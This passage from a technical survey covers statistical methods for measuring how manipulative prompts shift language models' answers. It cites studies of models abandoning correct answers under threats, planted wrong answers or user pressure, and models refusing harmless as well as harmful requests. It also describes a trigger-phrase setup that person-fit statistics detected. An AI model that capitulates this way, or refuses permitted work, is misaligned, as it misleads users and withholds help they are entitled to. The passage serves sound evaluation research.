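where T and W are 1 when the threat and the wrong answer are present and 0 otherwise. Five factors need six numbers instead of 32, or 16 with all the two-factor interactions. An and colleagues' regression has much the same form but leaves out the item difficulties.

This makes it possible to predict results for cells that nobody has run. Suppose the trait is 2.20 with a neutral prompt, 1.10 with the threat and 0.00 with the planted answer, and the evaluator never tested the threat and the planted answer together. The threat's effect is −1.10 and the planted answer's is −2.20, so adding both to 2.20 gives a predicted trait of −1.10. The model should then get an average item right 25% of the time, an item one unit harder 11%, and an item one unit easier 48%. If the threat and the planted answer interact, all three predictions will be wrong.

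Maia Polo and colleagues estimate a condition's score from the real answers where they have them and predictions for the other items. If a condition ran on 250 of 1,000 items with 60% right, and the average prediction for the other 750 is 52%, the estimate is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 52 = 54%. To spread the calls evenly, they give each new call to the condition with the fewest calls so far, and choose the least-used item that has not yet run under that condition.

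Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, can badly exaggerate effects when each item has only a few answers. In the earlier example, a threat turns 170 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. In the Rasch model, only the items whose answers changed provide information about the size of the shift, and the correct estimate is the logarithm of 170/20, or 2.14. But if the evaluator also estimates a separate difficulty for every item from its two answers, maximum likelihood gives exactly twice that, 4.28. With eight answers per item, the estimate is roughly a seventh too high. A mixed model like the one Islam and colleagues fitted largely avoids the problem because it treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution.

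### Items that measure ability may not measure susceptibility

Susceptibility is the difference between two traits, one without the manipulation and one with it, so a useful item has to be informative at both levels. Suppose a manipulation lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 2.94 on every item. If the difficulties are known and n similar items each run once in both conditions, the variance of the estimated shift is (1/I₀ + 1/I₁)/n, where I₀ and I₁ are an item's information without and with the manipulation:

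| Right without manipulation | Right with manipulation | Information about ability (I₀) | Variance of estimated shift × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.25 | 25 |
| 81% | 19% | 0.15 | 13 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.0475 | 25 |

The 50% items are no better than the 95% items for measuring the shift, although an adaptive test of ability would choose them first. The best items have difficulties halfway between the model's trait levels with and without manipulation, so the evaluator needs a rough estimate of the shift to find them.

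Ordinary calibration tends to discard easy items. Li, Tang and colleagues discard items that the calibration models get right more than 95% of the time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer. The models got most of these right, and many were about safety. Such items are useless for ranking models on ability, but a model that abandons its correct answers to them under pressure has a serious problem.

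The table assumes that the manipulation shifts every item equally. If it doesn't, choosing items by their information about ability can produce a completely wrong answer. Suppose a threat leaves all the 50% items at 50% but lowers the 95% items to 50%. An adaptive test would use mostly the 50% items, so we would wrongly conclude that the model resists threats.

The error can also go the other way, because models often give in more readily on questions where their answers already vary. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, to see whether the answers varied. They then suggested a new wrong option and recorded how often the model switched to it. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions where its answers had all agreed and on 77.2% of the rest. Its overall rate was 9.9%,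 because its answers rarely varied. An evaluator who tested only questions with varying answers and treated them as typical would get a rate nearly eight times the overall one.

Guo and colleagues treat yielding when certain and yielding when uncertain as separate phenomena, but a single shift in log-odds across all items would also produce a gap between the two rates. A shift of −3 lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 83% on one item and from 70% to 10% on another. The results for Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions are harder to explain this way, since the model switched on 4.9% of the questions it was certain about and 4.6% of the others.

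Selecting items because manipulation changed a model's answers to them creates a different bias. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from items on which pressure had already made a model abandon a right answer. The 16 models tested gave in to pressure 55.2% of the time on average, but this rate applies to items selected for being vulnerable, not to medical questions in general. An evaluator who wants the average effect on a benchmark should draw items from it at random, at least until there is evidence that the manipulation affects all items equally.

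### Testing whether a manipulation moves all items equally

Psychometricians have a name for items that don't shift with the rest: *differential item functioning* (DIF). In a school test, an item shows DIF if pupils of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right. In a manipulation test, the groups are conditions. The additive model then needs an extra term:

log-odds = θ_i − b_j + g_ij

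Here g_ij is the additional movement of item j under condition i, beyond the shift shared by all items. Suppose a language model's log-odds of answering correctly are 2 on both a trivia question and a drug-dose question, which is an 88% chance. A threat doesn't change the log-odds on the trivia question but lowers them by 2 on the drug-dose question, to a 50% chance. The additive model applies the average shift of −1 to both questions and predicts 73% for each.

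Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for DIF between English and translated versions of two benchmarks, using about 100 language models. They fitted a Rasch model in each language and chose as *anchors* the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking had changed least across languages. They used the anchors to put English and the other language on a common scale, then calculated how far each remaining item's difficulty had shifted. They divided each shift by its standard error and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%.

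An evaluator could replace the languages with a neutral and a manipulated condition, but the anchors need more care. Any movement the anchors share becomes part of the common shift, which is a nuisance in a translation study but is the susceptibility that a manipulation test measures. If the anchors happen to resist the manipulation, the common shift will be close to zero and most other items will appear to have DIF. It is better to define the common shift as the average over all items and measure each item's deviation from it.

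The other difficulty is that, with only one language model, all the evidence about an item has to come from repeats, so each item needs many answers. For an item at around 50%, it takes about 63 answers in each of two conditions to detect a deviation of 1 in log-odds from the common shift with 80% power. For 1,000 items, that is 126,000 calls, about as many as the complete grid with 32 conditions and four repeats.

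Some tests need less data because they don't identify which individual items are affected. The evaluator can sort the items into a few topics in advance and test whether the effect differs between topics. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a mixed model that lets the effect vary between items, then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the variance of the effect is greater than zero.

*Person-fit statistics* are another option if the item parameters are already known. They measure how improbable a pattern of answers is for a respondent with the estimated trait, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in the system prompt to be extremely cautious, either in one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. A person-fit statistic detected at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A change that affects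 every item equally can leave the pattern looking normal, so to find such changes they compared the trait estimated from a 40-item test with its earlier value. In a manipulation test, the change in the trait would measure the common shift, and the person-fit statistic would indicate possible DIF.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the Rasch model, not the other way round. Test designers in that tradition may remove items that don't fit. In a manipulation test, those could be the questions on which the language model is most vulnerable.

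### How specific the shifts are to each model

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide the best evidence that the shifts differ between items. For each of 240 short moral accounts, they wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. For each account, they calculated how much more the opinion raised the log-odds of the model abandoning the verdict than the remark did. They call the resulting list of 240 shifts an *item map*.

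The opinion moves some items more than others, and an earlier version of the same model often predicts these differences well. For Tülu-3 8B, the version from the preference-training stage removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure. A sibling model, trained from the same base by another route, removed only 19%.

This is a problem for adaptive tests of susceptibility, because calibration assumes that an item's properties carry over from the calibration models to the model under test. Huang and Cai's results suggest that this assumption fails for shifts, even between closely related models. But an evaluator testing a new version of a model could use the previous version to find the items most worth examining. In the larger Tülu-3 70B, the preceding training stage identified the most vulnerable items with a precision of 0.90, compared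 with 0.50 for a sibling model.

### Which assumptions manipulative prompts threaten

*Local independence* means that, once the trait and the item parameters are known, one answer gives no further information about another. A long conversation breaks this assumption if giving in on one question makes the model more likely to give in on the next. Starting a new conversation for every call prevents this, but items that share a passage can still be correlated. The usual check is Yen's Q3, which *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) calculates by correlating the prediction errors of each pair of items. Q3 works poorly on sparse designs. If every item runs under a random eight of 32 conditions, two items share only two conditions on average, which is too few for a meaningful correlation.

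The *one-dimension* assumption is that a single trait accounts for all the systematic differences between respondents. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that both the Rasch and the two-parameter model imply a common ordering, in which a language model with a higher trait value has a better chance on every item. When the respondents are conditions, the condition that does the most damage on one question must therefore do the most damage on all of them. The assumption fails if, for example, a claim of authority works best on medical questions and a claim of consensus works best on questions of taste.

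The assumption of a single trait is also doubtful when the respondents are language models. Islam and colleagues found that the strongest pressure differed between models, so the ranking of models by susceptibility can depend on the pressure used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data show a similar problem on the eight safety benchmarks, none of which measures sycophancy. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

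Standard item response models assume that success becomes more likely as a trait increases, which may be wrong for a trait such as deference. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that more ability always helps, but that both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each item a lower and an upper limit, and the language model should succeed if its trait lies between them. A language model that never changes its answer resists manipulation but also ignores users who correct a real mistake, and a test in which the user is always wrong can't reveal that second problem.

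The assumption of *stable item parameters* is the most likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues must assume that a question is equally difficult in every language, because otherwise subtracting one language's log-odds from another's wouldn't cancel the difficulty. For manipulations, the equivalent assumption is that pressure doesn't change the items' relative difficulty. A threat can use the same sentence for every item, but a planted wrong answer is different each time, and some are more believable than others. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 yielded more often to plausible suggestions than to implausible ones. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing wrong answers of similar plausibility.

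Discrimination seems to be less stable than difficulty. Dhar and colleagues compared the ranking of items in a mathematics test across 11 languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. The study tested translation rather than manipulation, but the result favours the Rasch model when an evaluator has to reuse item parameters on new prompts. A manipulation could also make all the answers more random, which would lower every item's discrimination. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows for this in judge models by giving each version of the prompt its own discrimination.

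### Attempts to fit a trait to sycophancy

Little work fits an item response model to sycophancy or persuasion. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes using the two-parameter model for *suggestibility*, with items that test whether a language model changes a correct answer under social pressure. The paper outlines a programme for such measurements but does not provide a calibrated bank of items.

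*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a common trait exists. Across 15 models, the rate of yielding to a single user's authority explained 31% of the variance in the rate of yielding to a group of other agents. The paper attributes this to a shared susceptibility factor. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.83, so the factor could be weak or strong. Differences in ability might also explain the correlation, if models that know less are more easily moved by both kinds of pressure.

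Ceiling effects can distort comparisons of how often models capitulate. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 capitulated less often than o3, at 13.0% against 18.0%. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-4.1's strong tendency to accept statements as true even without pressure, which left it little room to agree more. Across the paper's six models, however, the relationship between this tendency and capitulation was weak and far from statistically significant.

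A proper test would estimate two traits for each language model, ability and susceptibility, and check whether susceptibility predicts the model's behaviour on new items and under new pressures. The data for this may already exist, because *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* ran every item under all 13 pressure conditions for every model configuration. Researchers could fit both traits to some of the pressures and try to predict the models' behaviour under the rest.

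## Repeated measurements: how large each source of error turns out to be

An evaluator needs to know roughly how much error items, wordings, repeats and judges each cause in order to divide a budget sensibly between them. Researchers have measured this by asking the same questions many times, often with several wordings or judges. Nearly all of these studies concern accuracy or ratings of quality and safety. In a manipulation test, some of these errors cancel and others may be larger.

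### Comparisons between two models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on the same questions. It separates *prediction noise*, the variation between a model's repeated answers to one question, from *data noise*, the error from drawing one set of questions rather than another. In the paired formula for susceptibility, prediction noise corresponds to W₀ + W₁ and data noise to Var(d).

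At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to data noise was typically less than half that due to prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it was about a sixth. The SWE-bench figure comes from two training runs that started from the same model, so the resulting models had a lot in common.

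These ratios determine how much repeats can help. If the ratio is one half, asking each question four times instead of once cuts the standard error of the difference by 37%. If the ratio is one sixth, the cut is 48%, close to the 50% that asking four times as many different questions would give.

Repeats matter most when items run out, as they soon do on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level:

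| | One answer per item | Many answers per item, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired analysis | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired analysis | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The large gain comes only from doing both, because pairing alone leaves the chance variation and averaging alone leaves the variation in difficulty.

With one answer per question, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is close to that of either score alone, √(p(1−p)/N). This is expected if the items' true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1−p. Most rates then lie near 0 or 1, and the average variance within an item is p(1−p)/2. Two models with identical true rates differ only by chance, so the variance of their difference is twice this average, or p(1−p). Wang checked the rule on pairs of models with similar scores, so it may fail for a manipulation with a large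 effect.

The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. This is the result expected from Miller's argument against lowering the temperature.

### The average score of one model

Repeats do much less to reduce the error in a single model's average score. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) collected 50 answers to every question on four benchmarks from four open models. Compared with one answer per question, this cut the standard error by 9% to 50%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Asking fifty times as many questions once each would have cut it by 86%.

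They also report large gaps between the best and worst single runs, but chance can't explain all of them. Their standard errors imply that 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro should span about 1 point. The reported gap is 10 points, so something else probably changed between runs.

Messing measured several sources of error at once on 200 MMLU questions. Differences in question difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance in single answers. Another 21% came from some questions suiting one model better than another, and 20% came from variation between repeats. The wording of the prompt accounted for only about 0.5%.

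Messing then simulated three ways of spending the same budget. In the first plan, the model answered each item three times in a single wording, and in the second, only once in a single wording. For the third, Messing used the variance components to choose the numbers of items, wordings and repeats. This plan used as many items as possible and then added wordings, which roughly halved the error compared with standard single-wording evaluation. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the other plans.

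Adding wordings helps a lot even though wording explains little of the variation. Once all 200 items are in use, differences between them no longer add error to an estimate for that pool, and each new wording also brings a new answer. The other two plans can use at most 200 and 600 calls, so part of their disadvantage at larger budgets is that they collect fewer answers.

### Why repeats look valuable in one study and nearly worthless in the other

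Messing's MMLU figures can explain most of the apparent disagreement with Wang. For one model's average score, the three large variance components are 43, 21 and 20. Unlimited repeats would remove the 20, which is about 24% of their sum. When two models answer the same items, the 43 cancels from the difference between their scores. Each model still contributes 21 and 20, so unlimited repeats would remove about half of the variance of that difference.

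Susceptibility is also a paired difference, as in Wang's case, and the equivalent of the 21 is the variation in the manipulation's effect from item to item. Repeats are worth nearly as much as new items if a threat has much the same effect on every item, but much less if it overturns the answers on only a few topics. Huang and Cai's results on moral judgements suggest that effects vary between items, but nobody has established how much they vary in general.

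The effect of a manipulation's wording doesn't cancel as it can when comparing two models, because a threat appears in only one of the two conditions. In this respect susceptibility behaves more like an average score, so Messing's advice to use several wordings applies. The 0.5% for MMLU is a poor guide to how much the wording of a manipulation matters, because those wordings were a language model's close paraphrases of neutral instructions. In Islam and colleagues' paraphrase check, results varied about half as much across wordings as across pressures.

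### Agent tasks

Even in a paired comparison, new items can be a better purchase than repeats. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways for an agent to answer questions by searching the web. It either planned four searches in advance or adapted the later ones to what it had found. They ran both methods on the same questions and spent about 34 million tokens (the units of text that models process) in three different ways:

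| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The plan with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the plan with five answers and 12.6% lower than the plan with three searches. The result is less clear in terms of money, because fees depend on search charges and on discounts for text the provider has recently processed. Adding questions still works better than adding search runs at search prices up to $1 per 1,000 requests, but the data aren't sufficient to tell whether it works better than adding answers.

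Ning and colleagues also tested whether setting the temperature to zero could replace repeats. This cut disagreement between repeated answers to the same documents from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed (2.38 points against 2.36). The agent's consistency across repeats was therefore a poor guide to the precision of the comparison.

Even when the set of tasks is fixed, variation between runs can hide a moderate effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models in two agent frameworks. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each of two conditions, a manipulation would have to change the score by about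 4.2 points for the difference to be significant.

The noise is smaller when most tasks are either too hard or easy for the agent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. With four runs per task, the standard deviation of its score from random variation was 1.0 points. Treating all 512 runs as independent, with the same probability of success, would have given 1.75 points.

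This stability would be of little use in a manipulation test, because pressure can't lower the success rate on a task that the agent never solves. Those 83 tasks could show an improvement but no harm. They would also dilute any harm on the other 45, where a 20-point fall would lower the overall success rate by only 7 points.

The number of repeats an evaluator needs can differ between tasks in the same benchmark. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* measured how consistently five runs of the same configuration passed or failed a minimum standard. Consistency was 0.86 across all tasks but only 0.73 on a task that involved estimating the redshift of astronomical objects.

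### Judges

When a judge model scores the answers, disagreement between judges can be the largest source of error. Messing gave 141 responses to hazardous prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to three judge models, which classified each response as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which took 50,760 calls in total and cost about $12.

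The judges rated 94% of responses safe and mostly agreed on that rate, but they disagreed about which responses were unsafe. This disagreement, the interaction between item and judge, accounted for 43.9% of the variance in single verdicts. Unexplained variation, mostly between repeated calls, accounted for about 28%, and differences between the responses for about 18%. The wording of the judge's instructions made little difference.

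Although 28% is a large share for a single verdict, repeats hardly improved the average. Five wordings and three judges already give 15 verdicts on each of 141 responses at any one temperature, and the chance variation largely averages out over those. Messing used the components to compare 360 possible designs:

- Three wordings and three judges, with one verdict from each combination, cost nine times as much as one wording and one judge, and cut the standard error by 49%.
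- Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much, and reduced the standard error by only a further 3%.
- At the cost of the simplest design, using fewer items and more judges cut the standard error by 9%.

An evaluator can't reuse the 43.9% as a constant, because it depends on the scale and the choice of judges. On the log-odds scale, the share attributed to disagreement over particular items rises to 87%, because 94% is close to the ceiling. In a separate check, the share was 23.8% with the original three judges, 28.3% with three open models and 60.6% with three of the strongest closed models, so weak judges don't seem to explain the disagreement.

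In another demonstration, Messing compared judge models with nine people who had assessed whether 50 responses about political institutions favoured one country over another. Pipelines with one wording, one judge and one temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84% depending on the combination. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, higher than in 73% of the single pipelines, but averaging can't correct a bias that all the judges share.

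A single judge can also be inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), differences between repeated calls on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in judges' numerical scores. If the repeats are independent, averaging three calls would reduce that share to about 21%.

### The ceiling that a single judge sets

Anand measured how far a single judge's tendency to favour particular systems limits what more items can achieve, using 350,000 judgments of models under different prompt configurations. The measure is *reliability*, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, it can rise no higher than

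σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge))

The first term is the variance between systems, and the second is the variance in how much individual judges favour particular systems. The number of items doesn't appear. For ratings from 0 to 5, Anand estimated these ceilings:

| Benchmark | Six current judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |

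The first column is the better guide to current practice, because the panel of nine adds a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Even in the first column, the ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench is 0.798 before rounding, so one judge can't reach the conventional standard of 0.8 with any number of items. Five judges can reach it with 30 items.

Changing the judge's task can help more than adding judges. When Anand replaced the generic rating instructions with MT-Bench's template, which uses a 10-point scale and supplies some reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to three. Asking which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so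 an evaluator comparing neutral and pressured answers this way should run both orders.

Messing's results appear to contradict this finding but are compatible with it. When judges assessed political ideology, their disagreement over particular items accounted for about 13% of the variance with a rating scale and 38% with pairwise choices. But judges can disagree on many individual comparisons and still agree on which system wins more often.

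In a manipulation test, the two "systems" are one model with and without pressure. The ceiling would come from judges that differ in how they score pressured answers, for instance if one judge counts an apologetic but correct answer as giving in and another doesn't. Neither Messing nor Anand measured this. It could be a serious problem, because the ceiling is lower when the real differences are small. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, real differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of four sets of items. The problem doesn't arise if a program can score the answers.

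### Intervals that get worse as items are added

Messing also simulated an evaluator who picks one wording, one judge and one temperature at random, then calculates a 95% interval from the spread between items. The interval is meant to contain the average over all the wordings, judges and temperatures, but it did so 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% with 2,000.

The error from the arbitrary choices has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the scoring scale, while the calculated standard error falls from about 0.08 with 20 items to 0.008 with 2,000. Using three wordings and modelling their variation raised coverage to about 52%. Adding three judges raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it close to 95%.

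Messing set the three sources to similar sizes to make the effect of each visible. On real data, intervals that ignored these choices contained the target 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% on the safety ratings and 49% on the ideology ratings. Intervals that accounted for them contained it 93% of the time on both sets of ratings.

Someone who tries several configurations can also exploit this variation by reporting the most favourable result. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, picking the best of ten configurations raised the score by 0.26 on a 1-to-5 scale. Averaging over five wordings and three judges cut this inflation by 46%, while averaging over eight wordings with a single judge cut it by only 12%.

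### Items that come from the same source

Adding items helps less when they resemble the ones already in the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

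The correlation between results on variants of the same template was 0.74. By the design-effect formula, 100 problems from ten templates therefore give about as much information as 13.1 unrelated problems. Generating 1,000 problems from the same ten templates would raise that number only to about 13.5.

Software tasks from the same repository were much less correlated, typically at about 0.03. Even so, taking 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

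An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this problem. Its coverage on GSM-Symbolic fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten. Resampling whole templates raised the coverage with ten templates to 85%, but the same method had 0% coverage when all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, because there was only one source to resample. Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which gave 93% to 98% coverage on the concentrated samples.

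Evaluators who use a language model to turn a few scenarios into hundreds of test items should expect a similar loss. Pairing would not fully prevent this loss, because a manipulation may work better on some scenarios than on others. Qiu measured accuracy, so the correlation for susceptibility could be higher or lower than 0.74.

### Measuring the components in a pilot

These studies don't show how much the effect of a threat varies between items, wordings or judges. A model's accuracy could be very stable across wordings of a neutral instruction while its response to threats depended heavily on the exact sentence. Even for a single kind of task, components measured on one model can be far off for another. When Messing simulated planning a test of a cheap, noisy model using components from a more stable one, the predicted error was wrong by 55% to 59%. When he used the noisy model's components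 to plan a test of the stable one, it was wrong by 127% to 154%. The advice on which source of error to reduce next was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time.

A pilot on the model under test avoids this problem. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls. A manipulation test also needs the neutral condition, which adds 30 × 5 = 150 calls if the neutral prompt has one wording. If judges score the answers, at least two should score the same sample of answers from both conditions, so that the evaluator can check whether the judges agree about the change.

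Two repeats are too few to separate variation between items from variation between runs. With two search runs per question, Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5% of the variance to questions and 16.5% to search runs. With five runs on the same 48 questions, they attributed 31.6% to questions and 55.0% to search runs. The two-run pilot nevertheless predicted the standard errors of the three main designs to within 4%, perhaps because those designs also used only two or three search runs.

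Wang shows that calculating the variance within each item and averaging over items measures chance variation far more precisely than repeating the whole test and looking at the spread of the average scores. In an example with 100 items and five repeats, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times smaller. The estimate of how much the effect varies between items also needs a correction for chance variation. Without it, Wang's estimates from five answers per question had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

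A pilot of 30 items can still miss a rare effect entirely. If a threat changes the model's behaviour on 3% of items, there is a 40% chance that the pilot will include none of them. The estimated variation between items would then be close to zero, and the evaluator would plan a main test with far too few items to find the affected ones.

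## Tests that hide most of a complete dataset and estimate the rest

Researchers who already have a complete table of model answers can test a low-budget method by hiding most of the table, estimating the hidden answers from the rest, and comparing the estimates with the real answers. In an actual low-budget evaluation, a pilot can suggest how precise the design will be, but the evaluator never learns how wrong the final estimate was. Repeating the test with different hidden cells takes no new model calls and shows how often a method makes a large error. Because the answers are real, the test also reveals false assumptions about how models behave, which a simulation built on the same assumptions would not reveal.

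These tests treat the complete table as the truth, so a method gets credit for reproducing the table's mistakes, including those caused by errors in the answer key. Land and Bikel used an item response model to flag 874 of 19,164 benchmark items, and other models judged the answer key to be wrong or debatable for 81% of them.

### A hundred templates for the same questions

Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, the item response method that treats each prompt template as a respondent, and tested it by hiding most of a complete dataset. They ran 15 open models on all 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 templates, which differed in harmless details such as dashes and colons. For one model and an average subject, the full table has about 22,700 cells (100 templates by 227 questions). They then revealed only 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells per subject; 200 cells is 0.88% of the average table.

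PromptEval's balanced sampling spreads the revealed cells evenly over templates and questions. After 200 cells are revealed in an average subject, every template has exactly two answers and no question has more than one. Drawing the 200 cells completely at random would leave about 13 templates with no answers.

PromptEval then fits the item response model and predicts the hidden cells. The simplest version estimates a separate trait for each template. More accurate versions predict the trait from the template's features, such as its punctuation, or from a numerical summary of its text. With 200 cells, these versions estimated the score of the median template accurately. Estimating the 5th and 95th percentiles, which are close to the scores of the worst and best templates, usually took more cells. Results were similar on two other benchmarks, for which another group had published complete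 tables.

The baseline in these tests is weak because it estimates each template's accuracy from that template's answers alone. With two answers per template, every estimate is 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 70%, these estimates would be off by 29 percentage points on average.

A harder baseline to beat, which Maia Polo and colleagues don't report, would estimate every template's score as the average of all 200 answers. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 2 points, so the exact overall average would differ from a typical template's score by only 1.6 points. Pooling answers across templates probably explains most of PromptEval's advantage at the smallest budget, since one answer per question gives almost no information about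 which questions are hard.

The advantage over the weak baseline also shrank when the team kept only a fifth of the templates (20 for MMLU). A manipulation grid with 32 conditions is closer in size to 20 templates than to 100.

### Why good medians can come with poor extremes

Pooling makes the lowest accuracies look higher than they are, which is a problem for an evaluator looking for the worst manipulation. Suppose 32 conditions have true accuracies spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each condition runs on 50 random items. A separate average for each condition has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the overall average is known, the most accurate simple correction keeps only 37% of each condition's observed distance from that average. This *shrinkage* reduces the typical error to 4.0 points, but a condition whose true accuracy is 10 points below the overall average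 will, on average, appear to be only 3.7 points below it.

Shrinkage can make estimated scores more accurate while understating the differences that a manipulation test is meant to find. If a model's accuracy is 70% with a neutral prompt and 60% under a threat, estimates of 67% and 63% are each off by only 3 points, but they reduce the threat's effect from 10 points to 4. Estimates of 75% and 65% are each off by 5 points but give the correct effect of 10 points.

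PromptEval's main error measure also does not account for which template has which score. It sorts the true scores and the estimated scores separately, then compares the scores at each rank. If two templates score 60% and 70% and the method swaps them, the measured error is zero. In a manipulation study, swapping the scores for flattery and threats could lead an evaluator to warn people about the wrong one.

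In a separate experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues tested a procedure for finding the single best template. It ran in rounds, dropping templates that looked poor and using the remaining calls on the others. The templates it chose scored closer to the true best than those chosen by an earlier search method. An evaluator could reverse the procedure to look for the most harmful condition.

### Estimating a model's score from fewer questions

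Most tests of this kind hide questions instead of prompts. Their complete table contains many language models' answers to each question, all under ordinary prompts. The method uses a new model's answers to a few questions to estimate its score on the whole benchmark.

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) made this approach popular with *tinyBenchmarks*. They fitted an item response model to the answers of earlier models, grouped questions with similar parameters, and took one question from each group. Using 100 questions chosen this way, they estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions with an average error of about 2 points. They warned that a simpler version, which groups questions by their pattern of right and wrong answers across models, could fail if those patterns change over time.

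tinyBenchmarks gives every model the same questions, whereas Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive test by Hofmann and colleagues, chooses each question according to the model's answers so far. They tested it on 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models, taken at different points in training, with six benchmarks. One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. The other was how much the score jumped from one saved version to the next, relative to the total change over training. Lower is better for both:

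| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Jumps, 10 items | Jumps, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, item response model | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, item response model | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, adaptive selection hardly improves the predicted ranks but halves the jumps. That is encouraging for manipulation tests, which also look for changes in one model. Hofmann and colleagues use this result to answer Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who had criticised item response methods for making scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirm the problem for fixed sets of questions. With about 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had a jump score of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for random items. Adaptive selection reduced it to 6.1, so they attribute the noise to the fixed sets rather than to item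 response theory.

ATLAS, the adaptive test by Li and colleagues, also adapts the length of the test, stopping once the ability estimate is precise enough. The paper reports savings of up to 90% compared with full benchmarks. A comparison with 100 random questions is more useful for judging the selection rule. These are the average errors under the strictest stopping rule:

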